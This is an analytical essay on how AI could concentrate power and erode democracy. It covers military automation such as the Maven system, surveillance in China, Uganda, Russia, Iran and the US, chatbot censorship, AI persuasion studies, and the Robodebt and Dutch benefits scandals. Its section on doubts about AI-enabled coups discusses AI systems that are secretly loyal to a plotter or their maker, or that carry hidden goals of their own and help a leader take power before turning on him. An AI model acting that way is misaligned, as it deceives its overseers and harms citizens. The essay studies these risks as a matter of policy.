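An unlawful order is more likely to be carried out when it depends on fewer people, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose that 100 officials must carry out a leader's order, and that each independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 percent. With 10 officials, it is about 82 percent. If 100 copies of one AI system replace the officials and share a single disposition to refuse, they all make the same choice. If that disposition also gives a 2 percent chance of refusal, the chance that they all comply is 98 percent.

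In this example, an AI system is exactly as likely to refuse as an individual official. The leader gains because he faces one decision about whether to obey him instead of 100.

An AI workforce could also be a much stronger barrier to unlawful orders than a human one. If the AI reliably refuses them, every copy refuses, and the leader can't do what Nixon did at the Justice Department, where he went from one official to the next until one obeyed. But the AI would have to refuse nearly every time. If it refused each separate request 98 percent of the time, and the leader could reword the order 100 times, he would have about an 87 percent chance of getting at least one copy to comply.

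The calculation overstates how well human officials would check a leader in two ways. It assumes that a single refusal is enough to stop the order. If it took three, the leader would succeed about 68 percent of the time even with 100 officials, though one refusal could still alert the public. It also assumes that officials decide independently, but Singh's account of coups suggests that people watch each other closely. A hundred frightened officers who take their cue from one general may behave much like 100 copies of one AI. But the calculation also ignores that one brave refusal can encourage others.

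### A state that no longer needs taxpayers

Most governments rely mainly on taxes from ordinary people, which gives them a reason to keep those people educated, healthy and productive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this reason will weaken if AI does much of the work and generates much of the tax revenue. Citizens also serve in the security forces and the legal system, where AI could replace them too. All of this could happen without any leader planning it, but it would leave citizens with less leverage against a leader who wanted to seize power.

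The argument draws on research about the resource curse. Governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals rather than from taxing their citizens often become less accountable to them, and political scientists call such countries rentier states. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, applies the idea to states that would tax AI capital instead of workers. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Their experience supports a different worry, that a rich state can treat its citizens generously without letting them choose who governs.

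Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. If AI revenue works the same way, countries with strong institutions may have less to fear from it. A country would also be better off settling how to control and spend the money before it arrives than trying to do so afterwards.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, extends the argument from rulers to the rich and powerful. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, describes a worst case that he considers unlikely but too serious to ignore. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because riots threatened their safety and strikes stopped their factories. They also needed educated, healthy workers. If AI and robots can do the work, elites will lose these reasons to support public schools, welfare or democracy.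 They might even stop using markets. Carvalho imagines a family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house. The family no longer sells anything or pays wages, so the government has very little to tax.

Carvalho imagines a poorer state than Forethought does. He expects income tax revenue to fall sharply just as newly unemployed people need help. The government would have to reach a deal with the AI companies to tax them instead, and in return the companies would gain a say in how it spends the money. The leader would depend less on his citizens, but he would depend on a handful of executives who could also refuse him. The comparison with oil therefore fits best where the state owns the AI, because an AI company, unlike an oilfield, can object to how the government spends its money.

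Carvalho also considers what would happen if AI became so cheap that anyone could run it. The leading companies would lose much of their hold over governments. But elites would still not need workers, so he thinks democracy would remain in danger.

In *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, Saint-Paul (2025) gives a reason to doubt that elites would do so well. His economic model assumes increasing returns, meaning that goods become cheaper to make as firms sell more of them. If AI impoverishes the middle class, the mass market may shrink, and the owners of capital and technology could lose along with the workers. The rich would then have some reason to keep other people's incomes up, though this wouldn't give them a reason to let those people vote.

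Nobody knows when, or whether, governments will stop relying on workers for revenue. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a paper not yet peer reviewed, finds that models disagree widely about which occupations AI threatens. But *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) concludes that the automation of labour and the inequality it could bring are the main threat to democracies, with military automation and cheaper repression as contributing causes.

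### How far the US military has automated

The most extreme scenarios involve armies that can fight without soldiers, and the US has no such army. Its military's most important AI programme, the Maven Smart System, helps people choose targets and plan operations. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports and marks possible military targets, such as vehicles and weapons stockpiles. Palantir, its supplier, says the software makes no lethal decisions and people select and approve the targets, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026).

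The Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract for Maven worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in May 2025. In a letter of 9 March 2026, the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of September, which would give it stable, long-term funding. By 20 March, when Reuters reported on the letter, US forces had carried out thousands of strikes on Iran over three weeks, with Maven as their main AI system.

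In September a Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access across its enterprise*), and the system is now open to all of the service's commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many of these people probably have nothing to do with targeting, since the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, supply chains and budget data (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*).

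It is unclear how fast the number of users has grown. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reported more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024. But Palantir's chief technology officer had already told Congress in 2024 that there were "tens of thousands". The sources may be counting different things, such as account holders and regular users.

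The number of people Maven replaces matters more to the argument about refusal than the number who use it. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the Iraq war with about 20 people. The claim is second-hand and describes an impressive demonstration, and the two groups may not have done the same work. But if it is roughly right, the check provided by people who can refuse orders has already weakened in one part of the armed forces, without any autonomous weapons. If each person has the invented 2 percent chance of refusing, 2,000 people would almost never all comply with an unlawful order, while 20 people would all comply about 67 percent of the time.

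The Pentagon is also spending heavily on unmanned machines. Its 2026 budget was the first with a separate line for AI and autonomy, worth $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for unmanned aircraft. Most of these machines still need people to operate, maintain and arm them, so they are a long way from the robot soldiers in Forethought's scenarios. A leader who wanted to use today's US military against the country's institutions would still have to persuade a great many people.

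Google was the Pentagon's original partner on Project Maven, but it withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then took over the work. The employees' refusal changed Google's conduct, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from turning to another supplier.

### Doubts about AI-enabled coups

Ghana's officers had guns but couldn't govern a society that didn't want to cooperate. A ruler who seized power with AI might have the same problem, because he would need people to run power stations, treat patients and obey his courts. In the AXRP interview, Davidson replies that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who won't cooperate. This may be true eventually, but it requires robots that can do most physical work, which could arrive much later than AI that can plan a campaign or write a lawsuit. Until those robots arrive, a general strike would still hurt the ruler. Forethought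 cites an estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could one day cost less than $1, but it also says matching people at all tasks would take significant technical progress.

Davidson argues that a plotter doesn't need the whole army. If 10 percent of its AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis, he could make a coup look already complete. So designers can't make military AI safe just by having it stand aside whenever the law is unclear.

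Opposition parties, courts, newspapers and rival companies could also use AI to expose a plot or answer propaganda. Forethought agrees that a coup would be hard if everyone had the same capabilities, but people disagree about whether everyone will. Carvalho notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 showed in January 2025 that developers could achieve advanced capabilities much more cheaply than people had thought. But he adds that a government might restrict powerful AI to keep it from terrorists and hostile states, which would also keep it from the government's domestic opponents.

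The Pentagon has bought models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for its internal portal of AI tools, so no single developer could corrupt them all. But its Maven platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Croxton (2026) in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. A single platform is easier to use and probably works better, but it also gives a hacker or a disloyal insider one target instead of several.

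Institutions may also adapt before the danger arrives. Armies test new weapons carefully, and legislators can pass laws about who may command them. Forethought is more optimistic than its scenarios suggest, and believes countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if people start work on them early. But it fears that the capabilities will appear too quickly, or that a war will lead an army to deploy robots before anyone has decided whom they should obey.

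A leader who wanted to seize power could try to remove the safeguards first, but Forethought argues that he couldn't remove all of them alone. A government can't rewrite a supplier's contract terms without the supplier's agreement, and other powerful people would resist losing their ability to see what he was doing. Forethought also thinks that many leaders are opportunists who would seize power only if an easy chance arose, so even safeguards that a determined leader could break would prevent many attempts. These are good arguments. Forethought further claims that powerful people should support safeguards because nobody knows who will end up in a position to seize power. This is less convincing, because a sitting president knows he is in a better position than most.

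Finally, a president who replaced his officials with AI would have to trust it with his power, and possibly his life, even though he didn't build it and couldn't inspect it. The systems might be secretly loyal to the head of the company that made them, or have goals that nobody intended. He could ask another AI to check them, but then he would have to trust that one. This risk should deter a cautious leader, and it may be the best protection while AI remains unreliable. But Forethought points out that AI with hidden goals of its own might well help him take power before it turned on him. Losing his position at that point wouldn't restore the country's democracy.

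## What have governments done so far with AI surveillance, censorship and persuasion?

Chinese police bought a lot of facial-recognition software in the 2010s, and their purchases provide some of the best statistical evidence on whether AI helps a government suppress unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 between facial-recognition AI companies and police or other public security bodies. They compared these with 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from an automated database of news reports. The episodes include public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott, as well as street protests.

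When a Chinese prefecture (a large local district) had more unrest in one quarter, its police bought more facial recognition in the next. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how much something typically varies) went with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Some other factor could explain both, for example if fast-growing cities have more protests and richer police forces. Beraja and colleagues therefore controlled for local income, population and government revenue. They also used the weather, which affects whether people protest but isn't affected by police budgets. They estimated how much unrest came from local weather on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, and found that police bought more facial recognition after this unrest too.

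It's harder to measure whether the purchases worked, because police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead studied times when the weather favoured unrest. Such weather raised unrest less in places where police had already bought a lot of facial recognition. An increase of one standard deviation in past purchases reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter. The same increase in a combined measure of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, which suggests that police need software to make use of the footage.

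AI bought by public banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, which suggests that the result wasn't simply due to better government in the places that bought AI. Past unrest and the career prospects of local politicians didn't explain the result either. Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the software, and a larger share of the recruits took desk jobs. This fits the worry that AI lets rulers manage with fewer people, although these forces still had plenty of officers.

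The evidence has limits. Although the weather is random, the purchases aren't, so police who bought AI may also have changed in ways that the tests missed, such as by recruiting more informers. The main estimate is imprecise, and in two of the four versions of the analysis it just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The contracts don't show how police used the software. The news database omits unrest that nobody reported, though Beraja and colleagues got similar results for kinds of unrest that censors probably treat differently. They left out provincial governments' contracts, which make up almost 40 percent of the public security AI contracts in Xinjiang, where China has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs.

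Beraja and colleagues show that facial recognition probably made unrest in China somewhat less common, years before governments could buy today's language models. They don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Within two years of their first police contract after local unrest, facial recognition companies had released about 49 percent more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and they became three times as likely to start exporting. Autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy Chinese facial recognition in years when they have unrest of their own.

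### Uganda, Russia and Iran

A government that buys cameras can use them to watch its opponents, but whether it has done so is often less certain than headlines suggest.

Uganda paid the Chinese company Huawei at least $126 million for a national camera system with facial recognition. Police said the system would reduce violent crime, while opposition leaders feared that the government would use it on demonstrators, according to the South China Morning Post's *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*. In November 2020, Ugandans protested against the arrest of two presidential candidates, and more than 50 people died. Police confirmed that the cameras had helped them find some of the more than 836 suspects they arrested, according to Quartz Africa's *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), listed in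 the AI Incident Database.

Police used the system after a political protest, but nobody outside the government knows how much its face-matching software contributed to those arrests. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) implies that police credited the cameras with all 836, but the original report says only "some". Kampala Post's *Government to use CCTV Cameras to Identify and Arrest City Rioters* (2020) describes ordinary police work, with officers scrutinising videos and getting help from people already in custody. Some of the suspects may also have committed real crimes during the riots. The claim that Huawei helped the government hack the messages of the opposition leader Robert Kyagulanyi rests on a newspaper investigation and remains an allegation.

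The system also relied on people, with 522 operators and 50 commanders working in 83 monitoring centres. The government kept expanding surveillance, and in January 2025 it introduced digital number plates that it says can track private vehicles in real time, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Uganda* (2026).

Yet the government relied on much older methods around the election of January 2026. It shut down the internet (Human Rights Watch, *Uganda*, 2026). Soldiers then besieged the home of Kyagulanyi, President Yoweri Museveni's closest rival. They assaulted his wife and staff and switched off his security cameras, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Kyagulanyi escaped and was still in hiding nearly two weeks later, despite the national camera network.

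The European Court of Human Rights found in *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) that Russian police had used facial recognition to identify, locate and arrest a protester. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, a messaging service, worked out who he was and where he lived, and arrested him at a metro station a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for not notifying the authorities in advance, as solo demonstrators must when they use a "quickly (de)assembled object". The European Court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

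Glukhin's offence was so minor that police would probably not have spent much time looking for him without facial recognition. The technology therefore lets police enforce laws selectively with less effort. By September 2020, all of Moscow's roughly 175,000 public cameras had live facial recognition. But officers still had to watch Telegram, request recordings from individual cameras and arrest him.

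*Glukhin v. Russia* (Cocito, 2024) explains that, under the ruling, police may not use facial recognition indiscriminately on protesters unless the law has detailed rules and adequate safeguards. A government could therefore write such rules and keep using the technology, although the Court would still have to decide whether its use was necessary. The judgment did little to restrain Russia, which had stopped communicating with the Court in March 2022.

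Iran uses technology to enforce its headscarf law. According to the Irish Examiner's *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns*, UN investigators found that officials had installed facial-recognition software at the gate of a Tehran university and used drones to watch women in public. The investigators also obtained a police app called Nazer that lets the public report uncovered women in vehicles. Because the app lets volunteers take part in enforcement, including people who would never have joined the police, it shows that technology doesn't always reduce the number of people involved in repression.

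The Iranian government killed large numbers of people with ordinary weapons when protests spread to every province in the winter of 2025–26. It didn't need AI to replace its security forces, because they didn't refuse to fire. Witnesses described them shooting at crowds with rifles and heavy machine guns. The government cut off internet, mobile and landline communications on 8 January, according to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026). It acknowledged 3,117 deaths, while a human rights organisation that the investigators consider credible estimated more than 7,000.

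### Immigration enforcement in the United States

The clearest American examples concern noncitizens, who have fewer protections against the government than citizens. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that combines records to help officers choose whom to deport, manage cases and see who has already left the country. Agents also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a photograph of someone's face with government databases.

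A government is entitled to enforce its immigration laws, and better records could prevent some wrongful arrests. But in January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported court testimony that the app Mobile Fortify had returned two different names for the same detained woman. If agents trust the app over a person's documents, such a mistake could put an innocent person in detention.

Visa screening is a more direct worry for democracy because officials look at what people say. In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas, in a programme officials called "Catch and Revoke". In June the department told applicants for student visas to make their profiles public, and in December it extended this to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas. Most countries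 would refuse a visa to someone who supports a terrorist group, but software, or a hurried official, may not distinguish support for Hamas from criticism of Israel.

Some people were detained over what they had written. Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student, co-wrote a student newspaper article criticising her university's response to the war in Gaza. The US government revoked her visa, and agents arrested her in March 2025. She spent about six weeks in detention before a federal judge ordered her release.

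In September 2025 William Young, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, ruled after a trial that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian views. He found that they had meant to frighten others into silence. In January 2026 he ordered a remedy, but it protects only members of the academic associations that sued, and higher courts can overturn his decision.

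Young's ruling is strong evidence that the government punished people for their speech, but much weaker evidence that AI made this possible. At the trial, an ICE official testified that a team of analysts had worked through about 5,000 names, most from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of hatred of Israel. The work was slow, and the people who did it knew what they were doing and later had to testify about it. A language model could search the posts of every visa holder in the country, leaving no analyst to explain the choices in court.

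Three labour unions sued in New York in October 2025 to challenge the monitoring itself. They allege that the government uses AI and other automated tools to search for disfavoured opinions among visa holders and permanent residents, and that some of their members have stopped posting as a result. This case is more important for AI than the one in Massachusetts, because it concerns whether officials may watch everyone's speech before they punish anyone. It may also be harder to win, because the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) that people generally can't sue just because they know about a surveillance programme and feel inhibited by it. They have to show a more specific harm, such as losing a visa, and someone who quietly deletes a post may not be able to.

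### The cost of reading everyone's messages

A language model can read messages very cheaply. Suppose a country has 10 million people who each send 50 messages a day, and the average message is 100 tokens long. (A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word.) That makes 500 million messages, or 50 billion tokens, every day. Small models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite have been available since 2025 for $0.10 per million input tokens. At this price, reading every message would cost $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year.

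A much stronger model would understand irony and coded language better. Such models typically cost $5 per million tokens, so the same work would cost $250,000 a day, or about $91 million a year, which is still less than Uganda paid for its cameras.

People could never do this work, because the country would need more than 312,000 full-time readers. A message of 100 tokens is about 75 words long and takes a fairly quick reader 18 seconds, so one person could read 1,600 messages in an eight-hour day. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, was one of the largest secret police forces in history relative to population. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees and a further 180,000 or so informers in a country of some 16 million people. It could read the letters of people it already suspected, but it couldn't read everything. A government using a language model wouldn't have to choose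 suspects before reading their messages.

The calculation covers the cost of reading messages but not of getting them, which may be the largest obstacle. Many popular services use end-to-end encryption, so even the companies that run them can't read what users send. A government would have to break into phones, force companies to redesign their products or settle for less private data. The last option is easier in the United States because a gap in surveillance law lets agencies buy some personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A government would also need a model whose supplier allowed such use or couldn't prevent it. Anthropic, for example, has refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans, but a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

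Errors would also be expensive, because the government would have to pay people to check them. If the model wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, it would produce 500,000 false alarms a day. Checking them all would take 2,500 officers if each could check 200 a day. And if one message in a million came from a real conspirator, a model that flagged all of these messages would find 500, so false alarms would outnumber correct ones by 1,000 to one. A second check by a better model would remove many of the mistakes, but somebody would eventually have to decide whom to arrest, and the government would still need police, judges and jailers.

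A ruler who mainly wants to frighten people may not care much about surveillance errors. If citizens believe that the government reads every message, many will censor themselves, and a few arrests of innocent people might strengthen the effect. The Stasi's informers had a similar effect because people never knew which colleague might report them. Cheap surveillance is therefore more useful for intimidating people than for finding conspirators, and intimidation also requires fewer officers.

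Governments could use language models to read every message a whole population sends, but there is no documented case of one doing so. There are signs of interest in narrower versions. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media. According to the users' documents, the tool sent reports on protests in Western countries to Chinese security services, but OpenAI couldn't confirm this.

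### State influence on chatbots

Governments can also influence what people learn from AI. China does this openly through its rules for public chatbots. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared how Chinese and American models responded to 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused to answer about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models were also more restrictive than the American ones when questioned in English. This suggests that Chinese-language training data only partly explains the difference, and that the Chinese developers had deliberately limited the answers.

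Propaganda in the training data can affect a model without its users or developers noticing, whereas users can see that something is missing when a model refuses to answer. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Waight, Yang and colleagues found large amounts of text from China's state-coordinated media in an open collection of Chinese-language training data. They also found that commercial models had memorised phrases typical of this propaganda. These results show that the models were trained on the material, but not that it changed their answers.

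To test this, Waight and colleagues further trained an open-weight model on Chinese state media, and it then answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably. They also put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, and the Chinese answers tended to be more positive. The training experiment is good evidence that propaganda can bias a model. The language comparison is weaker evidence, because Chinese and English texts also differ in ways unrelated to propaganda. Neither result shows that the Chinese government intended to influence chatbots. For many years it has published large amounts of its own material on the Chinese internet and blocked much of the alternative in order to influence human readers, and models learn from the text that remains.

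The United States government uses its purchasing power to influence how language models answer. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and follow a principle of "ideological neutrality". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office published guidance for agencies in December. A supplier whose model breaks the rules can lose its contract and may have to pay to replace the model.

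There is a reasonable case for the order, since taxpayers of every party pay for these models and a tax official shouldn't get political opinions from a chatbot. The order applies to what agencies buy, and it says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Companies can comply largely by disclosing how they instruct their models. But the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology, and the administration decides which other views count as dogma. Developers usually build products for the government and the public from the same underlying model, so they might change both to keep a valuable customer. This gives the government a way to influence chatbots, though it doesn't prove that any chatbot has since given the public different answers.

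### Persuasion

In Forethought's story of an executive coup, a head of state wins landslides with AI that persuades voters better than people can. In experiments, AI has now partly reached that level. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is especially convincing because it measures people's actions rather than their survey answers.

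*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, helps explain how AI persuades people. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after a short conversation, and their changes in opinion were compared with those of a control group. Training models to persuade increased their effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual helped very little. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, whether or not the claims were true.

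In the most persuasive setup, opinions moved by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but nearly 30 percent of the model's claims were inaccurate. A government willing to lie could accept that level of inaccuracy. The result on tailoring suggests that a state with a detailed file on every citizen would gain less from those files than many people fear. In follow-up surveys a month later, somewhat more than a third of the change in opinion remained.

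These studies don't show that a government could control an electorate. Participants had agreed to take part and paid attention to the AI for several minutes, which few voters would do for a campaign. They often discussed policies on which they had no firm view, whereas people tend to care more about which party they support. In a real campaign, opponents would also respond. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested conversations about candidates before the 2024 US presidential election. A model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. These effects are larger than those of most political advertisements and could decide a close election, but they're far too small to produce a landslide.

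There have also been attempts to influence voters with AI. Segun and colleagues describe an organisation that used ChatGPT to write comments and articles about Ghana's presidential election until OpenAI banned its accounts. There is no good evidence that the comments and articles changed the result. In a survey of Californians described by the Carnegie Endowment, 57 percent were very concerned about AI-generated content in elections, and only 8 percent were very confident that they could tell real content from fake.

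The experiments may underestimate the danger in a country where the government controls other sources of information. Much of the effect should cancel out if the opposition has equally good AI and voters can hear both sides. But people who get most of their news from one state-approved chatbot already trust it with other questions, and nobody answers its arguments. No experiment has tested years of such one-sided contact. Studies of censorship and persuasion should therefore be read together, because an AI that moves opinions by a few points when people hear both sides could matter much more once a government has silenced its opponents.

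## Can automated administration weaken democracy without anyone intending it?

Automation can erode people's rights even when an agency only wants to save money or clear a backlog. Suppose a benefits office replaces the officials who decide claims with software. People whose claims fail may get a letter that gives no reason for the decision, because nobody in the office worked through the case. An official who misread the rules might have repeated the mistake in a few hundred cases, but software repeats it for everyone in the same situation. People who appeal have to disprove a calculation they can't see. The official who answers the phone didn't make the decision and often can't change it, and the programmers never met the claimant.

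Legislators decide who is entitled to a benefit. If an agency's software applies a different rule, the agency has in effect changed the law without a vote, which is a problem for democracy as well as for the people who lose money. This happened in Australia, and something similar happened in the Netherlands, both with far simpler systems than today's AI.

### Robodebt

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the incomes recipients declared with the pay employers reported to the tax office, often as a total for the whole year. In 2015 it began to treat the employers' figures as enough to establish a debt. If the figures didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the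 year, lose her job, and correctly claim benefits in the second half. The software would calculate her income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work, and bill her for benefits she had been entitled to.

A spreadsheet could do this calculation. The larger change was that people now had to prove they owed nothing. Compliance officers had previously reviewed the roughly 20,000 most suspicious files each year and asked employers for details when necessary. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Some people had moved and never got a letter. Others confirmed the annual figure because it was correct, without knowing how the software would use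 it. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online system.

The department had good reason to expect errors. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Also in 2014, lawyers in another department warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials then removed any mention of averaging from the proposal that went to Cabinet and wrote that the method of calculation would not change.

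Newspapers reported on obviously false debts within months, but the scheme continued for almost three more years. The ombudsman examined it in 2017 and accepted the department's assurances. Some people appealed to a tribunal and won because averaged income didn't prove what they had earned. The department corrected those people's debts and went on averaging everyone else's income. It could do so quietly because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. In 2018 outside solicitors advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but officials never had it finalised.

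Two women took the government to the Federal Court. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. The government's chief legal adviser then concluded that averages alone couldn't establish a debt. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone and settled the second case. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. A Senate committee estimated in *Accountability and justice* (2022) that about 433,000 people had received illegitimate debts. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*).

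The harm Robodebt caused was only partly unintended. Ministers wanted savings, and there is little sign that anyone set out to invent debts. But the commission found that a senior official had deliberately misled Cabinet, and that dishonesty and collusion had kept the scheme's legal problems hidden. Officials were present throughout, and some objected, but their colleagues worked around the objections. The scheme also didn't save much labour, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff.

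The commission also observed that a law to permit averaging would have met opposition in parliament. The government avoided that debate by putting the rule into software instead.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and settles the exact amount later. From about 2005 until 2019 it wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment, many as suspected fraudsters. Officials and judges read the law so strictly that parents could lose the entire year's allowance if a small part of their costs was undocumented. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. If the authority decided that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it refused them an ordinary payment plan.

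From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model, trained on past cases, to choose which benefit applications officials should check. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used applicants' Dutch citizenship status as a risk indicator, and ruled this unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who checked the highest-risk applications weren't told why the model had selected them. Officials who know only that a model has flagged an application may well look for evidence to justify the flag.

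The model was only one cause of the scandal. In the case that brought it to light, a team of human investigators who were suspicious of a childcare agency in Eindhoven had stopped payments to some 300 families who used it. The harsh reading of the law also predated the model. Software helped choose whom to investigate, but most of the damage came afterwards, from people's decisions and the law.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the Eindhoven agency, fought the authority for years on behalf of the parents. In 2017 the national ombudsman recommended compensation, as did one of the authority's legal advisers, whose memo her superiors ignored. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking questions, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws published what they found. The highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of the law in October 2019.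 In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and criticised legislators and judges as well as the tax authority.

The government resigned in January 2021, but two months later the prime minister's party won the most seats in the general election. Voters had many other issues to consider, and victims of an administrative scandal are usually too few to decide an election. The government first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and has since recognised about 40,000 as victims. Victims of such scandals depend much more on courts, journalists and stubborn legislators than on elections.

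Critics could explain what was wrong with Robodebt in a paragraph, which helped to end it. A law professor's article about averaging persuaded a tribunal member, whose decision prompted the solicitors' advice. Nobody could explain a large language model's decision so simply. If asked for its reasons, the model might write a fluent justification that had little to do with how it reached the answer. A modern system would be less likely to make Robodebt's particular mistake, though, because it could read someone's payslips and ask about the months without work.

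### Why an accurate detector can accuse mostly innocent people

A fraud detector that is right about most people can still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose a million people claim a benefit and 10,000 of them, or 1 percent, are cheating. A detector that catches 90 percent of the cheats and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claimants will flag 9,000 cheats and 49,500 honest people. About 85 percent of the people it flags are therefore innocent.

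The share of flagged people who are innocent depends heavily on how common fraud is. If 10 percent of claimants were cheating, only a third of those flagged would be innocent. Politicians who exaggerate fraud therefore make a detector's flags seem more reliable than they are. The Australian commission found that welfare fraud was minuscule, although ministers had for years talked as if it were common. Better technology would also help. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest claimants instead of 5, the innocent share would fall from 85 percent to 52.

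Even the original detector is useful if officials treat a flag as a reason to look at a file. They would find a cheat in about one file in seven, compared with one in a hundred if they chose files at random. But at the pace of Australia's old manual reviews, 20,000 a year, they would need almost three years to check 58,500 people. An agency that has just cut its staff will be tempted to send out the accusations and wait for people to object. Many innocent people won't object, because they are ill, afraid or unable to find their records, and their silence can look like evidence that the detector was right.

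If its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, a second, equally accurate detector would clear all but 2,475 of the 49,500 innocent people and still flag 8,100 cheats. But if both detectors were built on the same AI model, they might wrongly flag the same people, such as those with irregular work or several addresses.

### Automation in the US civil service and elsewhere

The US government has lost many employees while adopting AI. In November 2025 Scott Kupor, the head of its personnel office, said that about 317,000 people had left the federal workforce that year and 68,000 had joined. Most of the cuts reflected a political decision to shrink the government, and agencies hadn't first shown that software could do the work.

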